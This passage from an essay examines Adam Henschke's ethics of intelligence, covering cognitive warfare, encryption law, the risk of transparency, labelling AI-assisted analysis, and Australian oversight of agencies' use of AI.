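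In *How Big Tech is weaponising public opinion*, a 2025 University of Twente interview, Henschke defines cognitive warfare as sustained narratives, propaganda and disinformation that target civilians, mainly to erode their faith in political and social institutions. A state can also use these methods to support institutions. He calls algorithmic content a "force multiplier". Platforms show people whatever will hold their attention, and anger holds it well, so two people in the same household can end up with quite different pictures of the world.

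Henschke judges such influence by two values: human dignity and political autonomy, which is people's ability to decide what happens in their democracy. Manipulating, deceiving or exploiting people treats them as tools and makes their political choices less their own. In *Foundational Moral and Political Values*, a chapter of *Cognitive Warfare*, Henschke holds that these values should both guide and limit what liberal democracies do.

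The effect of the manipulation is harder to establish. The historian Thomas Rid thinks it unlikely that Russia's best-known troll farm had any discernible effect on how Americans voted in 2016. Henschke grants that this may be true in a narrow sense, but replies that influence can be "stochastic", meaning that a campaign may shift a population even if nobody can show that it changed a particular person's mind. He adds that the troll farm's wider aim was to break up the political community. But a claim about a population also needs evidence, such as a measured difference between people who saw the messages and people who didn't. Henschke offers little of that, so his conclusion that these operations had a "profound effect" on American politics is too strong. The moral objection to the operations doesn't depend on their effect, because an attempt to deceive voters treats them as tools even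 when it fails.

Generative AI is missing from both the interview and the book's chapter on technology. AI appears in the chapter as a means of profiling people and choosing what to show them. Kamphorst and Henschke come closer in a footnote warning that someone could use recordings of video calls to train deepfake software. The chapter does show how much of the work people once did by hand. By Wylie's count, the Vote Leave campaign and its contractor sent 1,433 different messages before the Brexit referendum, and the Russian troll farm employed staff to write its posts. A language model can write a separate message for every voter and answer the replies. Under Henschke's two values, deception by such a system would be wrong, just as it is when a person does it. It is less clear how those values apply to a chatbot that says only true things but chooses them to suit the listener.

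### When security seems to require it

A security official might object that a state under threat cannot accept these limits, and Henschke himself supplies some of the evidence for this. In 2019, an Australian gunman who had put his manifesto online killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Police and agencies in other countries then had to deal with people who praised him or planned to copy him. They needed information from abroad to respond to threats from their own residents.

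Henschke describes a citizen's right to privacy as *pro tanto*, meaning that it holds unless something weightier overrides it. An agency may watch someone who endangers others, provided that the surveillance is necessary, proportionate and aimed at the right person, and that the agency gets a warrant where it needs one. It may therefore reuse personal data, but it has to justify each reuse, which is much easier for one suspect's records than for a whole population's.

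On influence, an essay in Small Wars Journal groups Henschke with writers who would hold the West to Kantian norms of autonomy and dignity, and it calls for a more fundamental rethink of how to fight adversaries who accept no such constraints. In the interview, Henschke allows that influence could be justified where it leaves people better able to make informed choices and strengthens the institutions on which political autonomy depends. By that standard, a government could presumably correct a false rumour about a vaccine under its own name, but it could not deceive its citizens for their own good. He also wants everyone from primary school pupils to politicians to learn how to recognise disinformation. Even honest correction can fail. After the 2020 American election, many people who believed that Donald Trump had won took official denials as further proof of a plot.

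True information released to do damage is a harder case. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole Democratic Party emails, and WikiLeaks published them. The emails were largely genuine and showed that party officials favoured Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders, which voters had some reason to want to know. The leak arguably helped people make an informed decision, so it fails Henschke's test mainly because it was meant to weaken democratic institutions. But the Church committee's findings about the FBI also weakened trust in an institution, and rightly. Henschke could reply that exposing abuse strengthens democracy in the end. An agency that used that reply to decide in secret which truths the public should hear would have great power over the people it serves.

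## Accountability, oversight and public trust

A traditional safeguard against that kind of power is to keep intelligence and politics apart. Michael Hayden, who led the US National Security Agency and later the CIA, said that intelligence deals with the world as it is, while a president dreams of a different one. On this view, spies should not make policy and politicians should not tell spies what to find. In *Beyond Independence*, the ninth chapter of the 2024 book, Henschke calls this two-way independence a myth, but still worth aiming for.

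### Independence and trustworthiness

Elected politicians set intelligence agencies' budgets and appoint and sometimes dismiss their heads. Agencies cannot be both accountable and fully independent, because accountability requires an overseer who can make them change their behaviour. Intelligence also affects politics. Shortly before the 2016 American election, FBI director James Comey had to decide whether to announce that the bureau had reopened its investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He feared that an announcement might sway the election and that silence might ruin the bureau's integrity. He chose to announce it, but either choice would have involved the FBI in politics.

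Henschke still sees good reasons for wanting independence. Analysts under political pressure tell leaders what they hope to hear. Politicians who are too close to an agency may protect it when it breaks the law. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for decades, kept personal files on politicians and let them know it, which gave him unelected power. Henschke argues that in each case people really want an agency that deserves their trust. He therefore replaces independence with trustworthiness, which has three parts: the agency's intelligence is reliable, it predictably stays within limits, and its staff act for the sake of national security. He had used a similar account in earlier work on cybersecurity and self-driving cars.

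Trust is an attitude, and people can hold it or lose it for bad reasons. In a 2018 poll, 73% of Republicans agreed that members of the FBI and the Justice Department were using investigations to delegitimise Donald Trump, but the poll could not show whether the investigators deserved this distrust. People can also trust something that doesn't deserve it. In a case that the book's next chapter uses to make a point about encryption, the FBI and the Australian Federal Police secretly ran An0m, a supposedly secure phone that about 12,000 people in 90 countries bought. Criminals trusted it so completely that they discussed exact sums of money on it.

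Henschke's account of predictability is too optimistic. He writes that a ban on torture lets the public predict that intelligence officers will not use it. But American law already banned torture when the CIA waterboarded prisoners after the September 11 attacks. A rule makes conduct predictable only if someone enforces it. Good intentions are also hard to check from outside, since Hoover could have said that he was protecting the nation. Henschke leaves the question of how an agency could prove its trustworthiness for another discussion, and the book's last two chapters provide part of an answer.

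### Australia's encryption law

In 2018 Australia passed a law that lets its authorities require technology companies to help them access encrypted messages. Critics objected that any weakness a company created for Australian police would also be open to criminals and foreign governments. The head of the agency making the demand decides whether it is "reasonable and proportionate", practicable and technically feasible. When an intelligence agency makes the demand, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS) reviews it only afterwards.

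Henschke, Walsh and Bradbury accept that agencies need some discretion over encryption, because the cases vary so much. They call outside scrutiny before a decision forward-looking accountability, and they object to its absence. Their description of the law is slightly too simple, because an order to build a new capability has to come from the Attorney-General and the law forbids demands for a "systemic weakness". But their objection stands, because a minister's approval is not independent review.

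The three authors want agencies to be able to explain each decision, including which values conflicted, how the agency weighed them and what it gave up. Suppose an agency decides not to break a suspected terrorist group's encryption, and the group carries out an attack. The public would rightly demand an explanation. The agency might answer that breaking the encryption would have made everyone's communications less safe. The authors do not necessarily endorse that answer and admit it is controversial, but they think it could be legitimate.

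They conclude that citizens who want strong rights must accept some risk. If people decide that encryption is too important to weaken, they must accept that it will sometimes hide the plans of dangerous people. They say democracies already tacitly accept such risks for the sake of privacy. But tacit acceptance does little to justify a trade-off that an agency makes in secret, because people cannot accept a risk that nobody has told them about. The argument is stronger if the agency has explained its general policy before anything goes wrong.

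They do not discuss screening software, but the same reasoning applies to it. A program that scores people flags those above a threshold, which someone has to choose. In the earlier invented example, the program caught 99 of 100 threats and wrongly flagged 9,999 innocent people. Suppose a higher threshold would catch 90 and wrongly flag about 1,000. An agency that chose it would miss nine more threats to spare about 9,000 innocent people. The agency could write down its choice and reasons and show them to an overseer before the program screened anyone, whereas an officer's hunch is much harder to examine in advance.

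### The risk of transparency

In the book's last chapter, Walsh and Henschke add a principle to just intelligence theory, the risk of transparency. It holds that an agency should act so that publicity would not undermine the purpose that justifies the act. They argue that technology has made leaks more likely, so an agency should consider beforehand what would happen if people found out. They do not expect agencies to publish everything, but overseers should be able to check afterwards how an agency applied the theory's other tests, and to assure the public that it did.

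The authors contrast two cases. In Pakistan, the CIA recruited a doctor, Shakil Afridi, to work on hepatitis B vaccinations (the authors mistakenly call it a polio programme) in the part of Abbottabad where it suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. The CIA hoped DNA from the needles would show whether his family lived there, but it is unclear whether Afridi obtained any. American forces killed bin Laden in May 2011, and Pakistan later jailed Afridi. Once the story came out, militants who opposed vaccination could point to a real plot. By 9 July 2014, Pakistan had 90 of the 115 polio cases reported worldwide that year. Some people already feared that vaccines were a Western plot, so the figure doesn't show how many of those cases the CIA caused.

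The Australian state of Victoria had some of the world's longest and strictest lockdowns. Its political leaders, health advisers and security officials explained the measures at daily press conferences and withdrew many of them as the danger fell. Voters then re-elected the premier with a large majority. Walsh and Henschke conclude that openness preserved public trust in Victoria and that secrecy damaged it in Pakistan.

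The Pakistan case does not fit the principle as neatly as they suggest. The CIA used vaccination as cover to find bin Laden, and he was dead before the story became public, so publicity damaged vaccination but not the CIA's purpose. To rule out the operation, the principle would have to protect the purposes of any institution an agency uses, as well as the agency's own. The principle also needs to limit how soon the publicity it considers would come. A phone tap is useless once its target hears of it, so if the principle covered immediate publicity, it would forbid almost all secret work.

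The principle appears in two versions, and whether it amounts to a test of public approval depends on which one an agency applies. In the first, the agency asks whether the public would still trust it after learning what it does, which is close to an opinion poll. A majority might approve of spying on an unpopular minority, and might be furious with an agency that had rightly left a group's encryption alone. In the second, the agency asks whether its decision would still be justified if it became public. This is a better test because the agency must give reasons that hold up under scrutiny, whether or not they are popular. It resembles Kant's principle in *Perpetual Peace* that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim is incompatible with publicity.

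Victoria is weak evidence for the better version. The election result suggests that people approved of the government, but it cannot show that the lockdowns were justified, and Walsh and Henschke note that experts still dispute whether harsh lockdowns were the best response. In the Pakistan case, the people who lost most from the US agency's operation were not even US citizens, and a poll might well have found that Americans approved of it.

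An agency that uses AI could follow the principle by disclosing its policies and keeping its methods secret. If it published exactly which behaviour its software flags, its targets would avoid that behaviour. It could still disclose what kinds of records it screens, what happens to people it flags and how often the flags are wrong. If officials could not defend even those facts in public, they would have a reason to doubt the programme.

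### Warning leaders about weak intelligence

Leaders who receive intelligence also need to know how far to trust it. Henschke, Walsh and Bradbury return to Curveball, the informant behind the false claims about Iraqi weapons, to argue that information about a source and its reliability should stay with the intelligence at every stage. Doubts can easily disappear when someone shortens a report. In the ninth chapter, Henschke writes that Senator Chuck Hagel thought the condensed version of the American assessment of Iraq was "doctored" to suit the White House.

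The three authors apply this to open-source intelligence, which is made from publicly available information. During the war in Ukraine, a 20-year-old American student calling himself Intel Crab sat in a dormitory studying satellite images, TikTok videos and security feeds, and shared his findings with more than 220,000 followers. Some amateur analysts delete posts that turn out to be wrong, but by then a mistake may have spread widely, and an adversary can plant false material. They therefore say that no decision should depend on open-source collection alone, and that every report using it should make this clear. This warning should not suggest that secret information is automatically better, since Curveball was a secret source.

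They also think governments owe something to civilians who help them. Ukraine asked volunteer hackers to join its cyber defence, and a volunteer may not understand how Russia could retaliate. The government should warn such people, try to protect them and perhaps compensate them if hackers steal their money.

The original argument for the labelling duty does not cover analysis written by AI, but the same reason applies there. A general label such as "AI-assisted" would soon appear on nearly every report, and a minister would learn very little from it. A useful label would state whether the software translated, selected or summarised the material or drafted the judgment, and whether an analyst had checked the original sources. The analyst would also have to check that the summary kept the sources' own warnings. If a program summarised two copies of one planted post, a hurried reader might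 think that two sources agreed.

Models whose reasoning nobody can inspect are harder to label. A language model can give reasons for its conclusion, but those reasons may not be what produced it. An analyst can still report how often the system was right in similar cases. That record would explain why the agency uses the system, though not why the system reached this conclusion about this person. The record may be enough for deciding which satellite image to examine next. Before an agency recommends detaining someone, or tells a leader that an attack is coming, it should have evidence that a person can check without relying on the model.

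The US Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) has proposed a bill with a section on clear labels for AI outputs in targeting work. The duty in Henschke's book is broader because it also covers the many reports analysts produce that have nothing to do with targeting.

### Auditing the software

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) deals directly with the software that Henschke's theory mostly leaves aside. It reviews 131 texts, identifies five sets of ethical challenges and makes recommendations for each. Blanchard and Taddeo did not draw the parallels with Henschke in the last column.

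| Challenge | What Blanchard and Taddeo recommend | Closest idea in Henschke's work |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Decide which data are relevant before collecting them | Proportionality and fitness for purpose |
| Explainability and accountability | Choose models that people can interpret, and audit both the system and the organisation | Giving an account of decisions |
| Bias | Give analysts access to the data and the skills to check it, and use diverse teams | Testing algorithms and data for bias |
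| Authoritarianism and political security | Have an independent body assess the case for using AI | Forward-looking accountability and assurance |
| Collaboration and classification | Prepare staff and procedures before relying on AI | Institutional responsibility |

Their discussion of bias shows why auditors need to look beyond the code. EMBERS, the American forecasting programme, judged the mood of messages with a list of words scored in the 1990s by American college students, who gave "graduate" and "diploma" some of the highest scores. Its users applied the list to Latin America, where translated words may not carry the same feeling, so an auditor would have had to ask where the scores came from.

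Blanchard and Taddeo follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin on explainability. She argues that simple models are often about as accurate as opaque ones, but her claim applies to structured data with meaningful features, such as well-organised tables. Much of the material that agencies collect consists of images, recordings and ordinary text, so agencies will often have a reason to prefer opaque models. This makes Blanchard and Taddeo's recommendation about audits more important. The procedure they favour has 40 items and makes a particular person responsible for each requirement, from a system's design to its retirement.

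The independent body that Blanchard and Taddeo propose comes closest to what Henschke, Walsh and Bradbury found missing from the encryption law. The public would know that this body was responsible for assessing the benefits and risks of using AI. It would keep the details confidential but explain the possible effects on civil liberties. They also want it to share accountability with the agencies for misuse. This could backfire, because a body that has approved a system has a motive to defend it when it fails. It would be safer for one body to approve systems and another to investigate failures.

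Even a well-audited system may not improve decisions. Blanchard and Taddeo describe a US federal agency that tried using AI to generate leads for its investigators. The investigators had little time, put their own leads first and rarely followed those the AI generated.

### Oversight in Australia

Australia's Inspector-General has begun to ask similar questions independently of Henschke, opening an inquiry in January 2024 into six agencies' use of AI. IGIS (2024) found no need for immediate changes to its oversight, but encouraged the agencies to keep adapting their governance and their ability to audit and explain AI as they invest in new uses.

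The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *2024 Independent Intelligence Review* followed in March 2025. According to The Strategist's commentary on the review, *AI is reshaping security, and the intelligence review sets good direction*, agencies were using AI mainly for collection and for tasks such as sorting and translation. The review recommended principles for governing AI, senior-level responsibility for it, and training for senior officers in its uses and risks. It also called for the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, an official who reviews security laws, to examine the agencies' use of AI. Such an examination could lead to better rules in advance, but it would not put an independent check on each new system.

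The reviewers also recommended a panel of technology advisers for the oversight bodies. The Strategist's commentator would have preferred one panel for both overseers and agencies. A shared panel would make good use of scarce experts, but the same people might help an agency choose a system and later advise on whether the choice was sound.

*AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, an August 2025 report by Erskine, collects the recommendations of an Australian National University project on how AI could affect decisions to go to war. The Department of Defence funded the project, and Henschke was not among the researchers. One contributor, Sarah Logan, warns that agencies cannot easily inspect the data behind commercial language models, and that much of this data is English text from the internet. She wants common rules for buying such tools and objects to leaving national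 security out of the government's discussions of AI safety.

Toni Erskine and Jenny Davis point out that overseers cannot audit some of the steps by which a machine learning system reaches its output. Governments may also make deference to machines a habit, for example by allowing less time for checks. Labelling the judgments that came from software would then do little good, since a leader needs time to question them. Erskine adds that leaders may come to treat these systems as responsible for decisions that are still the leaders' own.

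Another contributor, Osonde Osoba, supports rules for the responsible use of AI but warns that inefficient ones could slow a state's decisions and so weaken its ability to deter an attack. This is a serious concern when missiles may be on their way. Most intelligence work allows more time, and even in an emergency an agency could use a system that overseers had already tested and approved for that purpose.
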